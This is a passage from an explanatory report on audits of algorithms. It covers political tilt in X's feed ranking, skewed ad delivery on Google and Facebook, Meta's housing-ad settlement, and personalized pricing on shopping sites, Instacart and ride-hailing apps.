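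Changing the profile had little effect on average. The researchers estimated how each of three signals affected six kinds of content. Only two of the 18 estimates were significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. When they examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. For every kind of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the persona-level effects were zero. If a signal raises the share of some content by 2 points for one persona and lowers it by 2 for another, its average effect is zero, so an audit that reports only the average would miss both changes.

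This is a good reason to look for differences between personas, but weak evidence for any particular difference, because each combination of persona and profile had only 20 accounts. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also could not confirm that X inferred gender from display names or location from IP addresses, so a null result may mean that X never inferred the persona's gender or location.

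The profile comparison requires only that the agents follow the same rule in every condition and are realistic enough for X to personalize their feeds. The results in the table depend more on realism, because GPT-4o's choices shaped what the algorithm learned. The accounts were also new and had chosen whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X influenced even the chronological baseline.

### What the published code reveals

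All of these methods measure the feed's output. X published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited the updated code to see how much an outsider could learn from it.

The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer used what they call a backwards walk. They listed the components that X describes as active or new, then started from the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each component back toward its source. At each step they checked whether the current feed could reach that code. They stopped when they found the source of a signal or when the trace led outside the published code, and they recorded the second case as a dead-end.

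One audit of X's feed sorted the algorithm's components into four classes. In Class I, both the logic and its settings are public, so an outsider can reconstruct what the component does. In Class II, the logic is public, but X can change its settings elsewhere. In Class III, the code calls an outside service or model whose workings are not public. A Class IV component appears in the code only as a name.

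One reply to a post can pass through several tiers. Suppose the reply's author pays for X's blue checkmark and the viewer does not follow that author. A public rule removes the reply if it is more than 48 hours old (Class I). Otherwise, an unpublished model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and reposts (Class III). The code then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It multiplies that score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow the author, which leaves about 56% of the original score. X can change both reductions and all the weights (Class II). In the published code every weight is zero, which taken literally would give every post the same score.

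Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends, places where the feed's current code depends on something X has not released. The missing parts include the ranking models, the real values of the weights, and the switches that determine which components run. Several dead-ends involve Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam, violent or low quality. The code shows where the feed uses these labels, but the release does not include the instructions given to Grok or definitions of the labels. One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment, but they could not determine whether unreleased systems use the label.

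The reachability check prevented false findings. Older code in the release refers to 36 settings that the release doesn't define. These settings belong to parts of the 2023 system that the current feed no longer uses, but without the check they could have been mistaken for secrets.

The code also left the effect of paid checkmarks unclear. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Yet Efstratiou and colleagues studied data from the month before the code's release and found that these accounts had no advantage over unverified ones after controlling for other traits. X may have added the boost later, or other parts of the ranking may have offset it. These explicit boosts no longer operate in the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives each author's checkmark status and can use it in ways outsiders cannot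 see. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their list of dead-ends to make precise requests under EU data-access rules.

### Whether the audits agree

In all the audits, ranking favored the right over the left. The tilt appears in data from 2020, February 2023, the summer of 2023 and November 2024, so it began before Musk bought the company. Whether it grew under him is unknown, because the researchers measured different things. Huszár and colleagues counted people who saw at least one post from a party, while Morosini and colleagues measured the share of posts in a feed. The 167% for Canada's Conservatives therefore can't be compared directly with the 23.3% for right-leaning posts.

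A feed can also amplify conservative posts and still contain more liberal ones. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up about a third of both. In the 2024 audit, even the agents' chronological feeds contained more right-leaning than left-leaning posts. The two samples followed different accounts, so this difference is not evidence that X moved to the right between 2023 and 2024.

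Two audits of how ranking affects news counted different things. Huszár and colleagues counted links to news articles posted by anyone and found that ranking generally increased the articles' reach in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues counted posts from news organizations' own accounts and found that in 2023 these appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Ranking could have promoted a commentator's post about an article while demoting the newspaper's own, so the results do not establish that the platform changed its treatment of news.

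Ye and colleagues found that partisan puppets saw more posts from their own side than balanced accounts did. Morosini and colleagues found that even left-leaning agents saw more right-leaning posts in their ranked feed than in their chronological one. These results are also compatible, because the first compares different accounts and the second compares two feeds of the same account.

All of these measurements of the feed date from November 2024 or earlier. In January 2026, X published a rewritten recommendation system in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyze.

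## Online advertising: who is shown which ad

Auditors of X's feed can compare it with a chronological one, but online advertising has no neutral version to use for comparison. Platforms deliberately show different ads to different people, and few users mind if men and women see ads for different clothes, though they may mind if the ads are for jobs or apartments. It is hard to tell who is responsible for such differences, because the advertiser writes the ad and chooses an audience, the platform picks which members of that audience see it, and earlier users' clicks influence those picks. Auditors have gradually learned to separate these causes, mainly by buying ads themselves.

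### Arrest ads and Black-sounding names

In 2012, Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name and got an ad suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record under that name. It did have arrest records under the names of three women called Jill, but its ads for those names didn't mention arrest.

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was a pattern. The ads appeared only for exact matches of a first and last name, so she needed the names of real people. She started with 63 first names, nearly all from two earlier studies, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, that had used birth records to find names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. She then collected 2,184 full names by searching for phrases such as "Ebony PhD" and by using PeekYou,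 a site that compiles profiles of people active online. Where she could find a photograph, the person's apparent race matched the name in 88% of cases for Black-associated names and 96% for white-associated ones.

Sweeney searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried ads supplied by Google. On Reuters, 60% of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-associated names contained the word "arrest" (291 of 488), compared with 48% for white-associated names (308 of 638). The ads for Black-associated names were about 25% more likely to contain the word. On Google's own site, the word appeared in 92% of the company's ads for Black-associated names and 80% of those for white-associated names, but the second figure is based on only 66 ads.

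The 25% figure leaves out searches that produced no Instant Checkmate ad, which were more common for white-associated names. When all Reuters searches are counted, about 35% of Black-associated names and 23% of white-associated names got an arrest ad, a relative gap larger than 25%. Sweeney's significance test treated every ad as independent evidence, although the results varied greatly between first names. Dustin, a white-associated name, got arrest ads 81% of the time, while Imani, a Black-associated name, got neutral ones 75% of the time. With only about 60 first names, the result is less certain than the test suggests.

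Sweeney could not determine why the arrest ads appeared more often with Black-associated names. An advertiser gave Google a list of names, one or more versions of the ad, and a bid. Google first showed all the versions equally often, then favored those that people clicked. Instant Checkmate could have assigned the arrest ads mostly to Black-associated names. It could also have supplied the same versions for every name. If users then clicked the "arrest" versions more often when the name sounded Black, Google's software would have shown those versions more often with such names. Sweeney also wondered whether the way Google stored ads for fast delivery favored versions it had already loaded.

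Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had assigned ad texts by last name, not first name. Both companies denied racial profiling, according to Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement*. Sweeney could not check either company's account from the ads alone.

### Randomized browsers

Sweeney compared existing names, whereas Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, assigned gender themselves. In May 2014 they ran 1,000 automated browsers and randomly set half to female and half to male on Google's Ad Settings page, where people could view and edit the profile Google used to choose their ads. Every browser visited 100 employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* site.

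Instead of choosing in advance which ads to compare, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by the ads shown to 900 browsers. When tested on the other 100, it was right 93% of the time. To check whether this was luck, they shuffled the gender labels a million times and almost never got such a good result. The ads that best identified male browsers were for a coaching service that promoted executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

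Random assignment makes it very likely that the gender setting caused the difference. The browsers never clicked on ads, so their own responses could not have caused it. But Datta and colleagues could not tell who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men, Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers might have outbid the service to reach women.

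The finding also depended on a single advertiser. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few for a significant result.

Another of their experiments found a gap in what Google disclosed. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse saw 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation center, while the control group saw none. Yet the Ad Settings page listed no interests for either group. The visited sites included the center's own, so the center was probably paying to reach past visitors. Someone who shared a computer with a real user could have guessed from those ads that the user had been reading about substance abuse, and the user would have had no warning of this from the settings page.

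### Buying ads as an experiment

The main advantage of a repurposing audit is that the researcher buys the ads and so knows what the advertiser asked for. In a study published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker used this method to examine an ad promoting careers in science and technology. They aimed the ad at both men and women, but more men saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women did not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them, so an advertiser with an ordinary budget loses more of the auctions for women.

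Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this explanation on Facebook and looked for others. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Whenever Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Facebook ranks the ads by

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality,

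where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click, the ad's quality score is worth $0.01, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad's total value is $0.03 for men and $0.02 for women. If a rival ad is worth $0.025 for everyone, the first ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. A one-point difference in predicted clicks has produced an all-male audience.

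Ali and colleagues first ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. This supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, because a low budget alone reduced the share of women in the audience.

They then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ad. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience more than 75% male, while a cosmetics ad reached one more than 90% female. The picture affected who saw the ad far more than the text did. Both audiences were skewed from the start, before many users could have reacted. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates.

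The researchers made pictures that only a computer could tell apart, to separate Facebook's predictions more clearly from users' reactions. They took five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made each 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square. The text and link were the same in every ad. When the researchers targeted all adult users in the United States, the audience was 58% male for the invisible "male" pictures and 44% male for the "female" ones. Users could not see the difference between the pictures, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the image data and used it to choose the audience.

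This is much stronger evidence about the platform's role than Sweeney or Datta and colleagues could offer. Users could still be the ultimate cause, because Facebook may have learned from past clicks which pictures men and women prefer. But Facebook acted on a prediction about a group before anyone had responded to the ad.

### Inferring race from delivery reports

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, and in which regions, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's name, address and race. They uploaded a list containing only white voters from one set of regions, including Raleigh–Durham, and only Black voters from another set, including Charlotte. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh–Durham had seen the ad, that person was probably white. About 10% of views came from outside the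 chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign a race to those.

This list alone cannot separate the effect of race from that of location. If 60% of an ad's viewers are in the Raleigh–Durham group of regions, they may have seen it because they are white or because they live there. The researchers therefore made a second list with the races reversed, so that the people listed in those regions were Black. If those regions again supply 60% of viewers, the two results average out to an even racial split, and location explains the difference. If they supply only 40%, the audience is 60% white both times, and location cannot explain it.

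With both lists, the audience for some housing ads was more than 72% Black, while for others it was only 51% Black. The ads differed in whether the property was for rent or sale and whether it looked cheap or luxurious. A generic ad unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was about 72% Black. Having equal numbers of Black and white names on the list therefore did not mean that an ordinary ad would reach the two groups equally, so the right comparison was with another ad rather than a 50–50 split.

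The researchers also advertised 11 kinds of job to the same people at the same time, so the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. But the job ads used only one version of the voter list, so some of the racial difference could reflect regional differences in interest in particular jobs. The gender results do not have this problem, because Facebook reports gender directly.

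### Similar jobs with different workforces

Facebook could argue that its ads for lumber jobs reached a mostly male audience because more men than women are qualified for the work. US law may allow an employer or platform to take qualifications into account. Comparing the audiences for lumber and cashier job ads can't show whether qualifications explain the skew.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) compared ads from employers whose jobs require similar skills but whose workforces differ in gender. For example, two companies might both be hiring delivery drivers with a license and a car, but most drivers at the first are men and most at the second are women. The auditor runs an ad for each company at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. If the platform is responding to qualifications, women should make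 up about the same share of the people shown each ad. If the first company's ad reaches a larger share of men, the platform is reproducing a difference between the workforces that the job requirements do not explain.

The researchers found such a skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. This considerably weakens the qualification defense and suggests that a large platform can deliver job ads with less skew than Facebook does. The result does not show why Facebook's predictions differed, since women may have been more interested in the company that already employed more women. LinkedIn may also still be biased, because other jobs or larger samples could give a different result.

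### The housing case against Meta

Regulators first focused on whom advertisers chose to target. In 2016, ProPublica showed that Facebook let it buy housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Those limits could not prevent the skew that Ali and colleagues found, because their ads had not targeted by race or gender.

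The US Department of Housing and Urban Development also accused Facebook of discrimination, and Facebook replied that the agency had no evidence about its delivery system. The agency's case led the Justice Department to sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected traits to decide who received housing ads.

The court approved a settlement six days after the Justice Department filed the suit. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and stopped using Special Ad Audience, a tool for housing ads. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people shown each housing ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it.

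The settlement measures this resemblance by gender and by estimated race. For each,

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

with the sum taken over the groups. The eligible share is a group's share of all ad views in the previous 30 days among people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The delivered share is its share of views of the ad in question. Suppose the eligible audience is 50% white, 20% Black, 20% Hispanic and 10% other, and the ad's views are 62% white, 12% Black, 17% Hispanic and 9% other. The differences are 12, 8, 3 and 1 points, so the variance is half of 24, or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the views between groups to match the eligible audience.

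While an ad is running, Meta's VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce it. Under the settlement, 80.1% of housing ads with at least 300 views must have a variance of no more than 10% by race, which Meta estimates from surnames and ZIP codes, and 56.8% must have a variance of no more than 5%. The targets for gender are stricter, at 90.2% and 78.3% of these ads.

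Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, checks Meta's compliance with its Justice Department settlement. It found that in one four-month reporting period, 81.3% of ads met the 10% limit for race and 58.8% met the 5% limit, so Meta passed both targets by a small margin. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, which suggests the arithmetic was right, but Guidehouse used summary data that Meta supplied and could not independently check who had seen the ads.

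### An outside test of the Variance Reduction System

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) by buying ads. Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, and the label activates the VRS, so the researchers could not run a housing ad without the system. Instead, they ran ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses, each with and without the "housing" label. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender, and spent $20 on each ad.

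Variance by race was above 10% for the unlabeled ad in all 18 pairs. For the labeled ad, it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 unlabeled ads.

Outsiders do not know the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the ads with the VRS on. This weakens the test because it made those ads likely to look closer to the target than the others. But the estimate cannot explain the whole difference, because ads that had reached very different audiences without the VRS reached similar ones with it.

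On average, ads with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people for the same money, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, the audience became more equal, but both groups being compared saw less of the ad. The researchers then ran separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, with an equal budget for each, and reached more people in every group than with the VRS. Ordinary advertisers rarely know the race of their audience, but Meta could split budgets for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

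Imana and colleagues also found loopholes in the settlement. It counts views rather than people, so if men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so a company could meet the 10% race target while leaving most views unadjusted, though the researchers did not find that Meta does this.

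Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, for which it has no legal targets. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as housing, its audience was 43–44% Black. With a job or credit label it was 55–60% Black, close to the 60–65% it reached with no label. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests the voluntary version is considerably weaker.

The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last through June 27, 2026. If oversight ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to prove to a court that the VRS meets its targets, even for housing. Outsiders can still test whether the housing label changes who sees an ad, for $40 per pair of ads.

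## Pricing: different prices for the same goods and rides

Price differences are easier to detect than skewed ad audiences because two people can look up the same hotel room at the same moment and compare prices. It is harder to tell what caused a difference, since several practices can produce one.

**Price discrimination** means showing different people different prices for the same item. Examples include student discounts and coupons, which most shoppers accept. Lawmakers call it "personalized" or "surveillance" pricing when a company uses personal data to set an individual's price. **Price steering** means showing different people the same items in a different order, so that some see more expensive ones first. The travel site Orbitz once ranked expensive hotels higher for Mac users in some places, but dropped the practice after a month. **Dynamic pricing** changes the price for everyone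 as supply and demand change, so two people get different prices only if they ask at different times or places. In a **random price test**, a company randomly assigns customers to groups and charges each group a different price to learn how much people will pay.

A random test fits the literal definition of price discrimination, but nothing about the customer determines who pays more. A company that charges extra in poor neighborhoods harms a particular group, while a random test distributes the extra cost by luck. The law also treats the practices differently, because most of the new American rules restrict the use of personal data and leave dynamic pricing alone. An auditor who compares one phone with another cannot tell which practice is at work. To do that, the auditor has to control the timing and run duplicate accounts:

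| Practice | What determines the price or order | Typical pattern in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Price discrimination by trait | Something about the customer | Accounts with different traits get different prices, and identical accounts agree |
| Price steering | Something about the customer, or chance | Prices agree, but the order of the items differs |
| Dynamic pricing | Time, place, supply and demand | Identical accounts agree at the same moment and differ minutes later |
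| Random price test | Chance | Identical accounts get different prices even at the same moment |

### Recruited shoppers on 16 websites

In 2012 Jakub Mikians and colleagues used fake user profiles to look for steering and price discrimination on many websites, and in a follow-up they recruited crowdworkers. They found several sites that personalized, mostly by the user's location. But according to *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, by Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, they ran no duplicate accounts to measure noise. Hannak and her co-authors used duplicate accounts in spring 2014, adapting a method that several of them had used to audit Google.

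The researchers tested ten general retailers, such as Walmart and Home Depot, and six travel sites. They excluded Amazon, where many merchants sell side by side, and airline tickets, partly because another team had looked for price discrimination on the websites of 25 airlines and found none. They ran 20 searches on each site, for products such as pillows or flash drives at the retailers, and for hotels or rental cars in ten cities on the travel sites.

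The researchers first paid 300 Americans $1 each to run the searches in their own browsers, 100 each for retail, hotels and cars. As in the Google audit, the searches passed through the researchers' server, which also sent each query from two fresh browsers with no cookies to measure noise. All the traffic reached the sites from Boston, so they could not set prices by a user's real location, a practice the researchers chose not to study.

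Nine of the 16 sites altered prices or rankings for the recruited users more than noise could explain. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites had more, and some of their prices differed by hundreds of dollars. One user saw a hotel at $633, while both fresh browsers saw it at $565. On sites where such differences were common, the recruited users saw the higher prices on average.

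Depending on the site, between 2% and 12% of users saw inconsistent prices on more than 0.5% of products. Many of these users got unusual prices on several sites, which suggests that they had something in common, but Hannak and colleagues could not identify it. They ruled out browser and operating system, and they could learn nothing about past purchases from the users' cookies, which were mostly random strings.

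### Measuring steering in a ranking

Steering leaves every price unchanged, so the researchers needed measures that compare whole pages of results. They used three.

The Jaccard index is the number of products that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. Two pages of ten products with eight in common contain 12 different products, so their index is 8/12, or 0.67. Kendall's tau compares the order of the products and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Neither measure uses prices.

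The third measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), comes from research on search engines, where it scores how near the top a page puts the most relevant results. Hannak and colleagues replaced relevance with price:

DCG = *p*₁ + *p*₂/log₂2 + *p*₃/log₂3 + … + *p*ₖ/log₂*k*,

where *p*₁ is the price of the first product on the page, *p*₂ the price of the second, and so on. Products further down count for less. To get nDCG, the researchers divided this total by the total for the dearest possible page, which they built by pooling all the products that the user and the two fresh browsers had seen and sorting them from most to least expensive.

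Suppose one shopper sees hotels at $300, $200 and $100, in that order, and another sees the same three in reverse. The Jaccard index is 1 because the hotels are the same, and tau is −1 because their order is reversed. The first shopper's DCG is 300 + 200 + 100/1.58, or about 563, and the second's is 100 + 200 + 300/1.58, or about 489. Their nDCG scores are 1 and 0.87. Reversing the order changes nDCG by only 0.13, so a small gap can reflect a lot of steering. A high score does not show that the site was trying to sell more expensive rooms, because the more expensive hotels may also be more popular.

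Newegg, Sears, Walmart and Priceline all reordered results for the recruited users. The new order followed price only at Sears, where these users saw cheaper products nearer the top.

### Accounts that differed in one attribute

To find out what triggers price differences, the researchers next ran automated browsers that differed in one attribute at a time. They varied the operating system, browser, login status, and history of clicks and bookings. In each test, one browser had an exact duplicate. To create booking histories, they reserved hotel rooms and rental cars that required no advance payment. Every night for a week, they used one account on each site to book the most expensive result and another to book the cheapest. The hotel bookings averaged $329 and $108 a night, respectively, and the researchers canceled all of them.

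Most of these tests found nothing, and none found anything on rental cars. The exceptions were:

| Site | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by $12 on average |
| Travelocity | Safari on an iPhone or iPad | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by about $15, and the order changed |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Random assignment to one of three groups | Some groups saw dearer hotels first, at unchanged prices |
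| Priceline | Having clicked on or booked cheap rooms | The order changed, but not in line with price |
| Home Depot | A mobile browser | Dearer products came first, and Android users got slightly higher prices on about 6% of products |

Home Depot showed Android users higher prices, but the average difference was only about $0.41, on one or two of the 24 products on a page. Its steering, which means showing different products to different users, was more substantial. On most days, mobile users saw almost none of the products that desktop users saw, and the mobile selection was more expensive. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been a side effect of running separate versions of the site, but they still count it as personalization because the user's device triggered the difference.

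The Expedia result shows why auditors need duplicate accounts. The supposedly identical accounts never matched each other, but each consistently matched other accounts that had nothing in common with it. Hannak and colleagues suspected that Expedia was assigning users to groups at random and using cookies to keep them there. Consistent with this, one of their browsers, which deleted its cookies after every search, kept changing groups. It landed in the three groups 62%, 21% and 9% of the time.

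Without the duplicates, the researchers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Expedia steered Mac users toward expensive hotels, and anyone who remembered Orbitz would probably have believed it. By chance, one of the two Windows 7 browsers was in the third group and the Mac browser was in the second, where the top hotels were more expensive. Comparing only those two browsers would have suggested that the difference came from the operating system.

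The second experiment does not explain why the recruited users in the first were mostly shown higher prices than a fresh browser was. The attributes that changed hotel prices all lowered them. Home Depot showed higher prices on Android, but none of the recruited users was on a mobile device. The researchers had therefore not tested whatever raised prices for these users.

The researchers sent drafts to all the companies involved, and two replied. Orbitz, which also runs Cheaptickets, confirmed that it had members-only deals but objected to the description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", which the researchers then removed. Expedia, which also runs Hotels.com, confirmed the random tests but denied varying prices for rental cars. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by their finding that real users saw altered car prices significantly more often than the controls, according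 to their project page at Northeastern University. Neither side could explain the discrepancy.

Two members of the team, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, studied Amazon with Le Chen in a paper published in 2016. They examined sellers' pricing software rather than price differences between buyers. Over four months, they tracked every merchant offering any of 1,641 best-selling products and looked for those whose prices closely followed a competitor's. They identified more than 500 that appeared to set prices by algorithm. Any harm from this practice, known as dynamic pricing, affects all buyers at once, so the study needed a long record of public prices but no fake customers.

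### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought Eversight in 2022 and used its software to run price experiments for retailers. On its website, Instacart told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes were negligible for any one shopper. It advertised a 1% to 3% rise in sales.

In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union to test whether Instacart shows shoppers different prices for the same goods. In four sessions by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, DC, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items. They selected store pickup where they could, so that delivery would not affect prices, then took screenshots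 and stopped before paying. The tests covered three Safeway stores and two Target stores.

The published summary describes an experiment with 437 shoppers. All of them submitted data, but the results come from only 193, 179 online and 14 in person. The researchers discarded the rest because screenshots were missing or showed the wrong product size, quantity or store. This was sensible, since the price of a larger box of cereal would have looked like a different price for the same product, but it left an average of fewer than 40 people per store.

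About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7% on average, because few shoppers got the highest price on everything. The basket in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

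Groundwork Collaborative and its partners extrapolated from the 7% to a cost of about $1,200 a year. Instacart's website puts grocery spending at $363 a month per person in a household of four, so

4 × $363 × 12 = $17,424 a year, and 7% of $17,424 is about $1,220.

The 7% is the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. One family would therefore pay $1,200 more than another only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and always got the most expensive basket, while the other family always got the cheapest. If shoppers are grouped differently for different stores and types of product, a family will pay more for some items and less for others, and much of the difference will cancel out. Even a family that always got the most expensive basket would lose less than $1,200 compared with the average shopper. The figure is a reasonable upper estimate of the gap between two households,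 but it overstates what the tests cost a typical household.

The researchers also checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart predicted the prices people saw, and found no meaningful link. Most volunteers fell into clear groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for each item. Random assignment to a few test groups would produce this pattern.

Instacart gave much the same explanation. It told the researchers that the tests were short and random, used no personal or demographic data, and involved only ten retail partners. It added that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data for discounts. Instacart also said that retailers set their own prices, but Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge to cover its own costs,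 and testing how large that charge should be.

The findings came out on December 9, 2025. On December 22, Instacart announced that it was immediately ending all item price tests, saying they had "missed the mark for some customers". The Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) that Instacart had offered the service since 2023 and declined to say how many customers had been in the tests. Instacart confirmed to Consumer Reports that it will still let retailers and brands test different discounts on different customers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*).

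Instacart withdrew its price tests two weeks after the audit was published, which is unusually quick for an algorithm audit. The subject probably helped, because five prices for the same eggs are easy to understand and at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Instacart had also never denied running the tests, so conceding would hardly contradict its earlier statements.

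### Ride fares

Ride fares are harder to audit than grocery prices because they change from moment to moment. In an audit published in 2015, Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied Uber's surge pricing, which multiplies fares when demand exceeds the supply of drivers. They ran 43 simulated copies of Uber's app for four weeks across downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan. Because the copies stayed in fixed places and checked prices constantly, the researchers could see that Uber updated its surge multipliers every five minutes and that the multipliers differed between zones. Some copies also briefly received an out-of-date multiplier, so two people standing together could get different fares even though Uber was not personalizing prices.

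Uber and Lyft have since replaced these visible multipliers with up-front fares, which an algorithm calculates for each request. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers price the same routes, usually within six minutes of each other and often within the same minute. The resulting report, *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, covers 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft, plus in-person tests in Portland, Oregon. Prices on each of the 30 routes fell into at least two clusters 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. For one Lyft trip across Kansas City, 55 volunteers got 29 different prices. About half were quoted roughly $40, but seven were quoted less than $31 and one about $65.

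Discounts account for much of this spread. In the Phoenix area, 18 volunteers recorded Uber fares for the same route at 5:47 p.m. The fares ranged from about $55 to $60 before discounts, a gap of 9%, and from $41.21 to $56.96 after discounts, a gap of 38%. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 volunteers saw starting fares of about $13 or $15 within the same minute, but final prices from $2.28 to $14.99. Both companies admit using personal data to decide who gets a discount but deny using it for base fares. Consumer Reports does not dispute the denial, but it questions whether market conditions alone can explain the differences.

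Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) denies that these were the same trips. Uber's prices can change within seconds, while a screenshot shows only the minute. The app also holds a quoted fare for a while, so two screenshots from 5:47 may show prices that Uber calculated at different times. Phones side by side can report different locations, which changes the pickup estimate. Both companies added that dozens of people checking the price of one route at once could look like a surge in demand.

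The last objection is the weakest. Wilson, who also worked on the 2014 study of shopping sites, told Consumer Reports that a few dozen people were unlikely to have such a dramatic effect in the busy places it chose. The objection about timing is stronger, because no volunteer was paired with a second phone that had an equivalent account and requested the same ride at the same second. Such pairs would have shown how much fares vary for reasons unrelated to the rider.

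Uber also argued, and was partly right, that a gap between the highest and lowest prices depends too much on outliers. After Consumer Reports (2026) announced its results, Uber wrote on June 25 that it had used the anonymized data to re-identify the volunteers and had found three user errors. Two people had entered the wrong address, and one had priced rides booked in advance, which usually cost more. Consumer Reports removed seven of several hundred prices, and the median gap fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. Such a large change from so few prices shows that the measure is fragile, though the corrected gap is still large.

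Uber reports that more than 80% of the original fares in the data were within 5% of the median. This is compatible with the 42.4% from Consumer Reports, because Uber described most fares before discounts, while Consumer Reports compared the highest and lowest final prices.

The two sides also disagree about whether some discounts were real. By the corrected count, 12.4% of advertised discounts appeared to be fake, because riders with the "discount" paid about what others paid without one. On one Florida route, the Uber app showed a volunteer a fare of $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95. Another volunteer saw the same $65.95 fare with no discount, and 40 more saw prices between $65.93 and $65.99.

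Uber responds that if the median fare on a route is $10 and one trip really costs $12, a $1 discount brings it to $11, and the auditors would wrongly call the discount fake. The logic is sound, but it doesn't fit the Florida case well. Market conditions could have raised one rider's fare to $82.08, but a genuine discount would be very unlikely to bring it back to within a few cents of what 40 others were paying. Uber also argues that a crossed-out price with the label "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares and not a discount, but few riders are likely to read it that way.

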